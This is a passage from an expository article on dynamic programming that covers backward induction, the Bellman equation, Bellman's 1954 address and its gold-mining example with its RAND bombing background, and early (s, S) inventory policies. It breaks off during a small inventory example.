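# Dynamic programming: Bellman's 1954 formulation and planning under uncertainty

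## Deciding in stages: states, policies and the backward calculation

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions when each one affects the situation in which the next choice arises. It is most useful when chance also affects those situations, so that nobody can predict them at the start. The calculation works backwards from the last decision. For every situation that might exist at that point, it finds the best action and what that action is worth. It then uses those values to find the best actions for the decision before, and so on back to the first. The American mathematician Richard Bellman set out the general theory in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, an address published in 1954. Its intended uses included planning factory production and scheduling patients at clinics.

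All such problems consist of repeated rounds, called *stages*. In each stage, a decision maker observes the *state* of a system, chooses an *action*, and incurs a cost or receives a return. The system then moves by chance to a new state. The number of stages is the *horizon*. It may be infinite, which adds complications, but the basic theory assumes it is finite.

The hard part of describing a real problem this way is usually defining the state, which is everything known at the moment of decision that matters for future costs and probabilities. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell uses the example of a battery whose owner trades electricity with the grid. The state is the energy in the battery and the current price, the action is the amount to buy or sell, and the next price is random. If the next price depends on yesterday's price as well as today's, yesterday's price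 belongs in the state too. Powell complains that most books on the subject never define the term properly, and asks that the information in a state be necessary as well as sufficient. Leaving out unnecessary information matters in practice because each extra item multiplies the number of states.

A *Markov decision process* is a sequential problem in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. Powell argues that any correctly modelled problem has this property, since a proper state includes everything relevant. Puterman and Chan (2022) point out in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* that "Markov" describes the system and its costs. The decision maker may still consult the whole history before acting, but doing so never helps.

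### A plan or a policy

Suppose a seller has three days to sell an item. One buyer comes each day and offers 2, 7 or 10 with equal probability, regardless of earlier offers. A buyer who is refused does not come back, and the item is worth nothing if it is still unsold after the third day.

One option is a fixed plan, a list of actions drawn up in advance. Here that means picking a day and selling on it at whatever price is offered. The three possible plans are equally good, since the expected price on any day is (2 + 7 + 10)/3 ≈ 6.33.

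A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state and stage. "Take only a 10 on the first day, a 7 or a 10 on the second, and anything on the third" is a policy. Puterman and Chan picture a policy as a lookup table with a row for each state and a column for each decision time. The seller gains nothing by refusing on the third day, so only six entries in the table require a choice between accepting and refusing, one for each of three offers on each of the first two days. This makes 64 possible policies.

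Bellman's address first uses the word "policy" for any sequence of decisions, then moves within a page to a rule for choosing each decision based on the current state. It does so for the practical reason that someone who knows what to do in the current state doesn't yet need to know what to do later. When chance plays no part, the distinction doesn't matter, because the starting state and the rule determine the entire sequence of actions, which could be written down as a plan. When chance is involved, a decision maker who follows a fixed plan can't use what they learn along the way.

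### Working back from the last day

The calculation that finds the best of the 64 policies starts on the third day and works backward. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, so before the offer arrives the item is worth 6.33. On the second day, refusing an offer leaves the seller with one more day, worth 6.33, so the seller does better to refuse 2 and accept 7 or 10. With two days left, the item is therefore worth (6.33 + 7 + 10)/3 = 7.78. On the first day a refusal is worth 7.78, so the seller does better to refuse 7 as well, and the item is worth (7.78 + 7.78 + 10)/3 = 8.52.

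| Day | Worth of refusing | Offer of 2 | Offer of 7 | Offer of 10 | Worth before the offer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | accept | accept | accept | 6.33 |
| Second | 6.33 | refuse | accept | accept | 7.78 |
| First | 7.78 | refuse | refuse | accept | 8.52 |

So the seller should refuse a 7 on the first day but accept it on the second, when the remaining time is worth less. Accepting a 7 on the first day lowers the expected price from 8.52 to 8.26, even though 7 is above the average offer.

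The best expected total obtainable from a given state onwards is the *value function*. When the totals are costs, the usual name is *cost-to-go*.

Following the policy forwards gives the same answer. The seller gets 10 in 17 cases out of 27, 7 in 8 cases and 2 in the other 2, for an average of 230/27, or 8.52. The best policy therefore ends with the lowest price about one time in fourteen. It is best on average, and Bellman was explicit that some such convention is unavoidable, because when the outcome depends on chance, nobody can maximise the return itself and one has to agree on an average to maximise instead.

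Seeing each offer before deciding on it is worth the difference between 8.52 and 6.33. The literature on such problems also compares the seller with a "prophet" who sees all the offers in advance and picks the highest. In this example a prophet would average 8.93, so seeing the offers one at a time captures most of the value of perfect foresight. If refused buyers stayed available, which is called recall, an ordinary seller could match the prophet by waiting three days and taking the best offer. The lecture notes *Optimal Stopping* treat problems with and without recall. With recall, the state has to include the best offer so far, which is irrelevant when refused offers are lost.

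However, observation does not always improve the expected result. Bäuerle and Rieder (2010), in *Markov Decision Processes*, describe a game with 16 red and 16 black cards. A dealer turns them over one by one, and at some point the player has to say "stop", winning 10 euros if the next card is black and losing 10 if it is red. If the player never says "stop", the last card decides the result. Watching the cards and waiting until the remaining deck is rich in black gives the player no advantage. Suppose two black cards and one red one are left. Stopping now wins with probability 2/3 and loses with probability 1/3, for an expected gain of a third of the stake. Waiting for one more card leads with probability 2/3 to an even deck, worth nothing, and with probability 1/3 to an all-black deck, worth the full stake, so the expected gain is again a third. Stopping and waiting have the same expected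 gain in every state, so the backward calculation gives the full game a value of zero and every strategy is optimal.

The three-day sale is a version of a problem that Arthur Cayley posed in 1875 as a lottery, as Ferguson (1989) recounts in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*. A person draws a ticket and may either keep it or draw again from the remaining tickets, up to a fixed number of draws. For tickets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, Cayley found the expectation to be 2.50 pounds with one draw allowed, 3.17 with two, 3.54 with three and 4 with all four. Ferguson identifies Cayley's method as the backward induction of dynamic programming, nearly eighty years before Bellman's address. Cayley's version is harder than the sale in one respect, because drawn tickets are not replaced. Each draw changes the odds of the next, so the state has to record which tickets are left. In the sale, the buyers'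 offers are independent, so the state needs to include only the present offer and the number of days remaining.

In 1956 Leo Moser revived the problem with independent draws. Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, gives the general rule for a seller with $n$ offers to come:

$$\mu_0 = 0, \qquad \mu_n = E[\max(X, \mu_{n-1})].$$

Here $X$ is a random offer, $E$ is the average over its possible values, and $\mu_n$ is the expected price before the first of the $n$ offers arrives. The seller accepts an offer if it is at least as large as the $\mu$ for the offers still to come. Using offers of 2, 7 and 10 reproduces 6.33, 7.78 and 8.52. The recursion is easy to compute but has no closed formula, even when offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Katriel shows that the problem becomes easier if offers arrive at random moments, at a steady average rate,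 instead of once per day. The recursion then becomes a differential equation with an explicit solution. For evenly spread offers and an item that is worthless if unsold, a seller who expects $m$ more offers before the deadline should accept anything above $m/(m+2)$.

### The Bellman equation

The sale is unusually simple in that a refusal costs nothing and has no influence on the next offer. In general the action affects both the immediate cost and the chances of what follows. For a horizon of $N$ stages, the cost-to-go then satisfies

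$$J_N(s) = c_N(s),$$

$$J_k(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \Big[\, c_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_k(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{k+1}(s') \Big], \qquad k = N-1, \dots, 0.$$

This is the *Bellman equation* for a finite horizon. The symbols are as follows:

- $k$ is the stage, counted forwards from 0, and $s$ is the state at that stage.
- $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$, and $a$ is one of them.
- $c_k(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $k$.
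- $p_k(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$.
- $J_k(s)$ is the cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ at stage $k$ to the end.
- $c_N(s)$ is the terminal cost of finishing in state $s$, when there is nothing left to decide.

The expression in brackets is the immediate cost of an action plus the expected cost of acting optimally afterwards. An action that minimizes this sum is optimal for that state and stage, so calculating the costs-to-go also produces the policy. Bellman's version for problems with chance has no immediate cost, because in the address he measures success only by the final state.

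The terminal cost can change the right decision on earlier days. Suppose a dealer will pay 5 for the item if it is still unsold after the third day. The seller now refuses an offer of 2 on the last day, and the value of having one, two or three days left rises to 7.33, 8.22 and 8.81 respectively. The seller also refuses a 7 on the second day, because waiting is now worth 7.33.

The sale is about maximising a return and the equation about minimising a cost, but the two forms are interchangeable. Define the reward $r_k(s,a)$ as $-c_k(s,a)$ and the value $V_k(s)$ as $-J_k(s)$, with the terminal reward likewise equal to $-c_N(s)$. The smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, so the equation becomes

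$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \Big[\, r_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_k(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k+1}(s') \Big],$$

and the same actions are optimal. To fit the sale into this form, let the state be the offer on the table, and add one more state, "sold", which the system never leaves and in which the seller earns nothing further. Accepting an offer of 7 brings a reward of 7 and moves the system to "sold". Refusing brings no reward, and the next state is 2, 7 or 10 with probability 1/3 each.

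Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, poses Moser's problem in its minimising form, which suits a buyer looking for a low price. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the buyer's expected price with $n$ draws is $V_n = E[\min(U, V_{n-1})]$, where $U$ is a random price. This gives 0.5 with one draw, 0.375 with two and 0.305 with three. A seller facing the same prices can expect 0.5, 0.625 and 0.695. The buyer's and seller's figures always add up to 1, because a price of $u$ is as good for one as a price of $1 - u$ is for the other. When $n$ is large, the buyer pays about $2/n$ on average, roughly twice what a prophet who knew every price in advance would pay.

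### The principle of optimality and a proof

Bellman derived such equations from a single statement, the *principle of optimality*. In an optimal policy, whatever the initial state and first decisions are, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the state" that those first decisions have produced. Bellman treats this as intuitive in the address and does not prove it. The intuition is that if the remaining decisions were not optimal, replacing them with better ones would improve the whole policy.

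The statement is slightly too strong if taken literally. Suppose the first day's offer is certain to be 10, and the seller's policy is to accept it but to refuse a 10 on the second day. Refusing would be a mistake, but the policy is still optimal from the start because the item is always sold on the first day. Shimkin (2011), in *Dynamic Programming*, therefore restricts the principle to states that the optimal policy reaches with positive probability. The backward calculation avoids the problem because it finds a best action in every state, reachable or not.

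The backward calculation needs a proof that it finds the lowest expected cost, and Shimkin's notes give one for finitely many states and actions. In terms of costs, the claim is that no policy has an expected cost below $J_k(s)$ from state $s$ at stage $k$, and that some policy achieves exactly that cost. The policies considered include those that depend on the entire history and those that choose actions at random.

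The proof is by induction from the last stage to the first. At stage $N$ nothing remains to decide, and the cost is $c_N(s)$ under any policy, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds at stage $k+1$, and consider an arbitrary policy in state $s$ at stage $k$. If the policy prescribes action $a$, the decision maker pays $c_k(s,a)$ and arrives in state $s'$ with probability $p_k(s' \mid s,a)$. From there on the expected cost is at least $J_{k+1}(s')$, since by assumption no policy does better from $s'$. The expected total is therefore at least

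$$c_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_k(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{k+1}(s'),$$

and this is at least $J_k(s)$, which is the smallest such expression over all actions. A policy that chooses by lot has an expected cost that is a weighted average of totals of this kind, and an average cannot lie below the smallest of its terms. So no policy beats $J_k(s)$. To achieve it, take an action that minimises the expression, and from the next state onwards follow a policy that achieves $J_{k+1}$, which exists by assumption. The claim therefore holds at stage $k$, and by the same step at every earlier stage.

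The recursion relies on three assumptions. Costs add up, so the expected total splits into the immediate cost and the expected remainder. The process is Markov, so the remainder depends on the state $s'$ and not on how the system got there. There are finitely many actions, so a smallest value exists. Finiteness is the easiest assumption to relax, and Bäuerle and Rieder give continuity conditions under which the recursion still holds for continuous ranges of states and actions. The other two are harder to relax, and the principle of optimality can fail for objectives that are not expected sums.

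The policy constructed in the proof depends only on the current state and stage, uses no randomness, and does at least as well as any policy that uses the full history. Ignoring the history also saves storage because, as Puterman and Chan note, the storage a history-dependent policy requires grows exponentially with the horizon.

### How much work the backward calculation saves

A problem with 10 states, 3 actions in each state and 10 stages has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed plans, because each plan is a list of 10 actions. That is few enough to try them all, but the best fixed plan may be much worse than the best policy, as it is in the sale. A policy specifies an action for each of the 10 states at each of the 10 stages, which is 100 choices among 3 actions, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A machine that evaluated a billion billion policies every second would need more than 10²² years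 to evaluate them all.

For each state at each stage, the backward calculation compares 3 actions using the costs-to-go already tabulated for the next stage, so it never compares whole policies. With 10 stages and 10 states, it evaluates 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 combinations of stage, state and action. Each evaluation sums over at most 10 possible next states, so the entire problem takes about 3,000 multiplications. Doubling the horizon to 20 stages doubles this work but squares the number of policies.

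## Bellman's 1954 address and the gold-mining problem

Bellman gave his address on September 3, 1954, at the American Mathematical Society's summer meeting in Laramie, Wyoming. He was 34 and worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force. According to the Society's *The Summer Meeting in Laramie* (1954), the meeting ran from August 31 to September 3, and Bellman spoke on the Friday morning, the last day. A footnote in the published text misprints the year as 1953, and the RAND typescript, from July 1954, wrongly gives the day as September 2.

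Near the start of the address, Bellman complains that the classical approach of comparing every feasible policy is a task so large that it "occasionally makes even a modern computing machine cringe". He blames this on a demand for too much information. If each of ten decisions is the choice of one number, the classical approach means maximising a function of ten variables, while a stage-by-stage calculation maximises functions of only one variable.

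### One equation in several forms

Bellman begins with processes in which chance plays no part. Let $z$ be the state, and let action $k$ change it to $T_k(z)$. If $f_N(z)$ is the best return obtainable from $z$ with $N$ stages to go, then

$$f_N(z) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(z)).$$

When chance does play a part, action $k$ leads to a new state $z'$ with a probability distribution $G_k(z, z')$, and the return becomes an average:

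$$f_N(z) = \max_k \int f_{N-1}(z')\, dG_k(z,z').$$

This is the Bellman equation from the previous section, without an immediate reward. Bellman was using equations of this kind in the early 1950s, although MacTutor's *Richard Ernest Bellman* traces the equation to a 1958 paper on stochastic control.

The third form is for a process that never ends. Bellman calls such a process fictitious but mathematically useful, because the number of remaining stages no longer matters and a single function $f$ replaces the whole sequence:

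$$f(z) = \max_k \int f(z')\, dG_k(z,z').$$

This simpler equation is harder to solve, because the unknown function appears on both sides and there is no last stage from which to work backwards. The equation alone doesn't determine $f$, since any constant function satisfies it. The information that singles out the right solution has to come from the particular problem.

The same reasoning extends to games. In Bellman's "game of survival", two players repeatedly bet against each other, each trying to bankrupt the other. The state is how much money each player has, and the value is the first player's chance of winning. The first player tries to maximise this chance and the second tries to minimise it, so the equation has a maximum over the first player's choices and a minimum over the second's instead of a single maximum.

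### Decisions at every instant

The last form is for decisions made continuously. Suppose a quantity $x$ starts at $c$ and changes at the rate $G(x,y)$, where $y$ is under the decision maker's control, and that returns accumulate at the rate $F(x,y)$ for a time $T$. Let $f(c,T)$ be the largest total return. By the principle of optimality, someone with time $T+S$ left should choose $y$ over the first interval $S$ so as to maximise the return from that interval plus the best return from wherever it leads:

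$$f(c, T+S) = \max_y \left[ \int_0^S F(x,y)\,dt + f(x(S), T) \right].$$

When $S$ is very short, $y$ hardly changes from its starting value $v$. The return from the interval is then about $F(c,v)S$, and $x$ moves to about $c + G(c,v)S$. Writing $f_c$ and $f_T$ for the rates at which $f$ changes with $c$ and $T$, the equation becomes approximately

$$f(c,T) + f_T S = \max_v \left[ F(c,v)S + f(c,T) + G(c,v) f_c S \right].$$

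Subtracting $f(c,T)$ from both sides, dividing by $S$ and letting $S$ shrink to zero gives a partial differential equation:

$$f_T = \max_v \left[ F(c,v) + G(c,v) f_c \right].$$

Engineers now usually call it the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The first term in the brackets is the return coming in at this moment, and the second is the rate at which the action changes the value of the state.

As a simple case, suppose someone has savings $c$ to spend over a time $T$, and spending at the rate $v$ gives satisfaction at the rate $\sqrt{v}$. Savings fall as fast as they are spent, so $G = -v$. The solution is $f(c,T) = \sqrt{cT}$, and the best spending rate is $v = c/T$, the savings left divided by the time left. The calculus of variations, the classical method for such problems, gives a constant spending rate fixed at the outset. The two agree as long as nothing unexpected happens. If half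 the savings disappear partway through, the classical schedule spends the rest too early, while $c/T$ still gives the right rate because it uses the current savings and time.

Bellman shows that his equation leads back to the Euler equation, the central condition of the classical method. He also points out that a constraint such as $0 \le y \le x$, which is awkward in the classical treatment, only limits the range of $v$ in the maximum. His derivation is formal, in that it assumes that a best choice exists and that $f$ is smooth enough to differentiate. He leaves continuous problems with chance out of the address because they raise conceptual questions that nobody had fully resolved.

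### Two mines and one fragile machine

The gold-mining problem is the address's main example of a decision process with chance. Someone owns two gold mines, Anaconda (A) and Bonanza (B), and a single machine. Anaconda contains an amount $x$ of gold. Each time the machine works there, it extracts a fraction $r$ of the remaining gold with probability $p$ and stays intact. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. Bonanza works the same way, with amount $y$, fraction $s$ and probability $q$. The problem is to choose which mine to work each time so that the machine extracts as much gold as possible, on average, before it breaks.

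The state is the pair $(x,y)$, and the value function satisfies

$$f(x,y) = \max \begin{cases} \text{A: } p\,[\,rx + f((1-r)x,\, y)\,] \\ \text{B: } q\,[\,sy + f(x,\, (1-s)y)\,]. \end{cases}$$

The best policy comes from comparing two orders of work, which Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, use for a slightly more general machine. Suppose the machine is going to visit each mine once and then continue optimally. The expected totals are

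$$\text{A then B: } \; prx + pq\,sy + pq\,f((1-r)x,\,(1-s)y),$$

$$\text{B then A: } \; qsy + pq\,rx + pq\,f((1-r)x,\,(1-s)y).$$

The last terms are identical, because both orders leave the same gold in the ground and the machine survives both with probability $pq$. The unknown function therefore cancels. A then B is better when $prx(1-q)$ is greater than $qsy(1-p)$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{prx}{1-p} > \frac{qsy}{1-q}.$$

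Each side is the expected gold from the next use of the machine in one mine, divided by the chance that this use breaks the machine. The rule is to use the machine in the mine with the higher ratio.

For example, let Anaconda have $p = 0.9$, $r = 0.2$ and $x = 100$, and Bonanza $q = 0.6$, $s = 0.5$ and $y = 120$. The ratios are 180 for Anaconda and 90 for Bonanza, so Anaconda should go first, even though one use there brings only 18 on average and one in Bonanza brings 36. Over two visits, A then B yields 50.4 on average, and B then A yields 46.8. Either order would yield 54 if the machine could not break between visits. Going to Anaconda first puts Bonanza's 36 at a 10% risk, which lowers the expected total by 3.6, while going to Bonanza first puts Anaconda's 18 at a 40% risk, which lowers it by 7.2.

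As long as the machine survives, the rule proceeds as follows:

| Use | Gold left in A | Gold left in B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 180 | 90 | A |
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 144 | 90 | A |
| 3 | 64 | 120 | 115.2 | 90 | A |
| 4 | 51.2 | 120 | 92.2 | 90 | A |
| 5 | 41.0 | 120 | 73.7 | 90 | B |

The machine reaches Bonanza with probability 0.66. That visit halves Bonanza's ratio to 45, and the machine then returns to Anaconda for three more uses. The policy brings in about 85.6 on average. Always taking the larger immediate expectation brings in at most 72.7, and staying in Anaconda throughout brings in 64.3.

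The formula for the rule is wrong in the address. In the digitised text, the denominators are $1-r$ and $1-s$ instead of $1-p$ and $1-q$. The separately typed RAND version has the same denominators, so the error is probably Bellman's own and not from scanning. With those denominators, the ratios in the example would be 22.5 for Anaconda and 72 for Bonanza, and the machine would start in the wrong mine. Shortly after the formula, Bellman correctly describes the rule in words, as a comparison of immediate expected gain with immediate expected loss. Both the proof by Bellman and Lehman and the history by Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, have the chance of breakdown in the denominator.

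### Completing the proof

Comparing A then B with B then A doesn't by itself prove the rule, since the best policy might not visit both mines in the next two uses. Bellman and Lehman complete the proof with a geometric argument in which $(x,y)$ is a point in the plane. The two ratios are equal along a straight line through the origin, which is $y = 2.4x$ in the example.

When $y$ is tiny compared with $x$, a visit to Bonanza risks the machine for almost nothing, so A is best in some strip along the $x$-axis. From any point below the line and close enough above this strip, a successful use of B leads into the strip, where the next choice must be A. But below the line, A then B is better than B then A, so B can't be best at such a point. The strip where A is best therefore extends further up, and repeating the argument extends it to the line. The same argument, starting from the $y$-axis, shows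 that B is best everywhere above the line.

The rule extends to any number of mines, with the machine always going to the mine with the highest ratio. Each ratio depends on only one mine, so the owner of fifty mines can calculate each ratio separately. A limit on the number of uses changes the best choice, at least near the end. In the example, the machine should go to Bonanza if it has one use left, because its survival no longer matters, but should start in Anaconda if it has two. Bellman and Lehman show that once the number of remaining uses is large enough, the best first choice is the same as with no limit.

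The policy is much simpler than the value function, which generally has no simple formula. In his 1984 autobiography, Bellman recalls being intrigued that the easiest way to express the solution was as an action, something he had never seen before. Dreyfus reprints the passage in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*.

Similar ratios appear in later work on problems without breakage. Many models multiply future rewards by a fixed discount factor at every stage, and Cowan and colleagues explain that this factor can be read as the probability that the process survives the stage. They describe an index that Sonin proposed in 2008, which is the largest obtainable ratio of expected reward before stopping to the probability of termination.

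### Where the ratio rule breaks down

Bellman hoped for a general principle behind the rule, but two colleagues at RAND, Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro, had found a counterexample in 1952. Klein's description of it as a case with three mines can't be quite right, because the rule holds for any number of separate mines. Bellman and Lehman report the counterexample with two mines, where the best policy divides the plane into four regions instead of two. The complication seems to be a third action, which in Bellman and Lehman's paper is to work both mines at once.

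Such an action can make the rule fail. Suppose each mine contains 100. Action A empties the first mine with probability 0.8, and action B empties the second with probability 0.8. Action C empties both together with probability 0.7, and any failure destroys the machine. The ratio is 80/0.2 = 400 for A and for B, and 140/0.3 = 467 for C. An owner following the rule would choose C and expect 140, but A followed by B has an expected yield of 80 + 64 = 144. C has a 70% chance of emptying both mines, compared with 64% for A followed by B, but the owner gets nothing if C fails and still keeps 100 if A succeeds and B fails. The exchange argument fails here because it requires each action's yield to be independent of the others, and C takes the gold that A and B would have taken.

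To understand the problem better, Bellman and Lehman studied a continuous version, in which the machine extracts gold steadily and runs a steady risk of breaking. With two actions, a line again separates the region where A is best from the region where B is best. Once the amounts reach the line, the machine divides its time between the mines in the proportion that keeps them on it. They also considered a third action, C, which works both mines. In the main case they studied, the best policy never uses C if it is riskier than extracting the same gold with A and B separately. If C is safer, there is a region where it is best, but the boundary between that region and A's depends on how the process will continue, so comparing present ratios does not determine it.

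Changing the objective also changes the rule. Suppose the owner wants to maximise the average of $e^{bz}$, where $z$ is the total gold extracted and $b$ is positive, so that value rises faster than the total. Bellman and Lehman find that $rx$ and $sy$ in the ratios then become $e^{brx}-1$ and $e^{bsy}-1$. With $b = 0.05$, the ratios in the original example are 15.5 for Anaconda and 28.6 for Bonanza, so the machine should start in Bonanza. For most objectives of this kind, the state must also include the gold already extracted, but for the exponential one that amount doesn't affect the best choice. In the continuous version, the best policy with two actions is the same for every objective that increases with total gold, including the probability of reaching a fixed target, because each instant adds so little gold that its value is practically proportional to its amount.

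### Improving a policy instead of a value

Most of Bellman's equations have no solution as simple as the ratio rule, so for these he uses successive approximation. One method, which he calls approximation in function space, is to guess a value function, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, take the result as the next guess and repeat. For gold mining, Bellman and Lehman prove that this converges to the only bounded solution, whatever the first guess, as long as the amounts of gold are bounded. The proof relies on the risk of breakdown. An error in the estimated future value matters only if the machine survives, so each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most the larger of $p$ and $q$, which is 0.9 in the example.

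The alternative is to guess a policy, which Bellman calls approximation in policy space. He illustrates it with an allocation problem. The decision maker divides an amount $x$ into $y$ and $x-y$. The first part earns $g(y)$ and shrinks to $ay$, the second earns $h(x-y)$ and shrinks to $b(x-y)$, and the decision maker then divides what remains in the same way, indefinitely. The equation is

$$f(x) = \max_{0 \le y \le x} \big[\, g(y) + h(x-y) + f(ay + b(x-y)) \,\big].$$

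Bellman's first guess is the policy of always putting everything into the second use. Suppose that use earns 100% of the amount invested and leaves half of it, while the first earns 90% and leaves four fifths. Starting with 100, the guessed policy earns 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, for a total of 200. The decision maker can do better by choosing freely once and then following the guessed policy. Putting everything into the first use earns 90 immediately and leaves 80, which earns 160 under the guessed policy, for a total of 250. Two free choices raise the total to 290 and three to 322. With more free choices, the total approaches 450, the return from always choosing the first use.

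These totals can never fall, because a decision maker with one free choice can always do what the old policy would have done. A higher value on the right-hand side of the equation then produces a higher value on the left, and the same holds at every later step. Bellman regards this *monotone convergence* as the main theoretical advantage of starting from a policy. It also helps in practice, because every total along the way is the return from a policy that somebody could follow. A guessed value function may be higher than any policy can achieve.

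In this example, the first free choice already gives the best policy, but the totals take many more steps to approach 450. Policy iteration would be quicker here because it works out the full value of each policy before improving it.

### Bombers, targets and earlier work

Bellman's imaginary mining machine represents a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, the mines represent targets, and the gold represents damage. According to his autobiography, the equation arose in "multi-strike analysis". Klein explains that in the summer of 1951 RAND was comparing types of bombers and plans for repeated nuclear attacks, in a project directed by Edward Quade. The story about gold allowed Bellman to publish the mathematics without revealing its secret application.

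The problem's odd features make sense in this light. The machine is fragile because air defences may shoot the bomber down. A failed use yields nothing because the RAND studies assigned no value to a bomb that fell short of its target. Allocation mattered because atomic bombs were scarce. The probabilities were hard to determine because the United States had dropped only two atomic bombs in war, so RAND estimated them by calculation and simulation. By 1950 its staff had worked out expected results for more than 400,000 bomber configurations.

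In the equation, the only loss when the machine breaks is the gold it might still have extracted. If the problem is read as a bombing plan, the equation assigns no value to the aircraft or its crew. Klein reports that one of the Air Force's major criticisms of RAND's studies was their treatment of airmen's lives, which the studies either left out or put a price on.

Bellman also built on earlier work. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which an inspector decides after each tested item whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another. At RAND in 1948, Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick analysed Wald's problem with a recursive equation, and they published the result in 1949. Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak took a similar approach to inventories in 1951, as Pierre Massé had to French reservoirs during the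 war. Bellman acknowledged his debt to Wald and to his RAND colleagues in his first paper on the subject, and the address cites the 1949 paper. Statisticians and economists had therefore already used equations of the kind he describes in the address as "wholly different from any encountered previously in analysis", though the description may be fair if it refers only to mathematical analysis. Bellman's own contribution was to recognise that one method applied to all these problems and to develop it as a general theory.

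### The story of the name

Bellman says in his autobiography that he chose the name "dynamic programming" at RAND in the autumn of 1950 to hide the fact that he was doing mathematical research. The Secretary of Defense, a man named Wilson, supposedly turned red and violent when anyone used the word "research". Bellman writes that "not even a Congressman could object to" the name, since "programming" suggested planning, and "dynamic" suggested change over time and could not be used as an insult.

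The dates don't fit, because George Marshall was Secretary of Defense in the autumn of 1950 and Charles Wilson didn't take office until January 1953. Moving the story to Wilson's time doesn't work either. Bellman's first publication on dynamic programming, *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, appeared in 1952, according to MacTutor, and Klein adds that the mathematician John von Neumann submitted it to the National Academy of Sciences in June of that year. The name was therefore in use at least seven months before Wilson took office. It may also date from after 1950, since Klein describes a 1951 RAND memorandum as older than the name.

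The word "programming" in the name needs no special explanation, because the American military already used it for drawing up plans and schedules. George Dantzig was working on linear programming for the Air Force in the late 1940s. Wilson was not yet one of the people paying for Bellman's work when Bellman chose the name, but Bellman may still have wanted one that wouldn't alarm those who were.

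## Ordering stock: when to reorder and how much

Three years before Bellman's address, economists used a recursive equation to decide when a storekeeper should reorder. At the start of each period, the storekeeper counts the stock of an item and decides how much to order, if anything. Customers then ask for a random quantity. The state is the stock and the action is the size of the order. The costs are a fixed charge for each order, a holding cost for units left over, and a shortage cost when demand exceeds stock.

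The fixed charge on each order makes the problem difficult. Without it, the storekeeper could top up the stock every period. An order should be large enough to justify the charge, but larger orders mean holding more stock.

### The Navy's two bins

In the summer of 1950, the US Office of Naval Research brought Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to RAND to study inventories, as Klein (2007) recounts in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*. The Navy's aviation supply office alone kept 250,000 different items, about twice as many as General Motors, and a 1953 estimate for the whole Navy was more than three million.

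Many businesses and some military units already used a "two-bin" rule. They kept their stock in two bins and reordered when the first was empty, so the second had to last until the delivery came. Klein finds the same reasoning in a 1939 talk to aircraft manufacturers by General H. H. Arnold, who wanted 3,000 planes for operations and 2,000 in reserve, "merely to take up the lag until you fellows get into production".

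Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, expressed the rule with two numbers, $s$ and $S$. If the stock is at or below $s$, the firm orders enough to bring it up to $S$, and otherwise it orders nothing. This is now called an *(s, S) policy*.

They began with demand that is known and constant. If customers take $x$ units per unit of time, an order costs $K$ and holding one unit for one unit of time costs $h$, the best order size is

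$$\sqrt{2Kx/h}.$$

Four times the demand therefore calls for orders only twice as large. This formula was already familiar to business writers. The new part of the paper was its treatment of random demand over many periods. Let $C(y)$ be the expected total cost of following a given (s, S) policy from stock $y$. Then

$$C(y) = \ell(y) + \alpha\, E[C(y')],$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the expected cost of the coming period, $y'$ is the stock at the start of the next one, and $\alpha$ is a discount factor. Unlike the Bellman equation, this one contains no minimum, because the rule has already fixed every action. Arrow and colleagues solved it for general $s$ and $S$ and then looked for the pair with the lowest cost.

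Klein writes that they did not solve a sample problem, but they came close. Their last example has exponentially distributed demand averaging one unit per period and a flat penalty $A$ whenever stock runs out, however large the shortage. They give the best $S$ for any chosen gap between $s$ and $S$. Minimising their cost formula over the gap as well gives

$$S - s = \sqrt{2K/h}, \qquad s = \ln \frac{A}{h\,(1 + S - s)}.$$

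The gap between the two levels equals the best order size when demand is known to be one unit per period, so randomness here affects only how high the levels are. With $h = 1$, $K = 8$ and $A = 100$, the storekeeper should reorder when stock falls to 3 and order up to 7. Raising the order charge $K$ to 18 widens the gap from 4 to 6 and lowers $s$ to about 2.7. The reorder level $s$ falls because a storekeeper who orders less often also runs low less often, and so can let stock fall a little further each time.

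The shortage penalty is usually the hardest cost to estimate, especially for a navy. Arrow and colleagues suggest checking it against the risk of running out that it implies. An officer who cannot put a price on a missing part may still know what risk is acceptable. In their single-period model, if demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, a flat penalty of 100 times the cost of buying and holding a unit implies a risk of about 0.3%, and a penalty of 10 times that cost implies a risk of about 5%.

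The paper adopted a rule already used in practice and optimised only its two numbers. It left open whether a more complicated rule would be cheaper.

### A small example

The backward calculation can answer that question for a particular case because it considers every possible order from every level of stock. Suppose demand in each period is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Holding a unit costs 1, being short of a unit costs 5 and placing an order costs 2. Deliveries are immediate, and customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery, so stock can be negative. The example leaves out the price of the units because waiting customers have to be supplied eventually.

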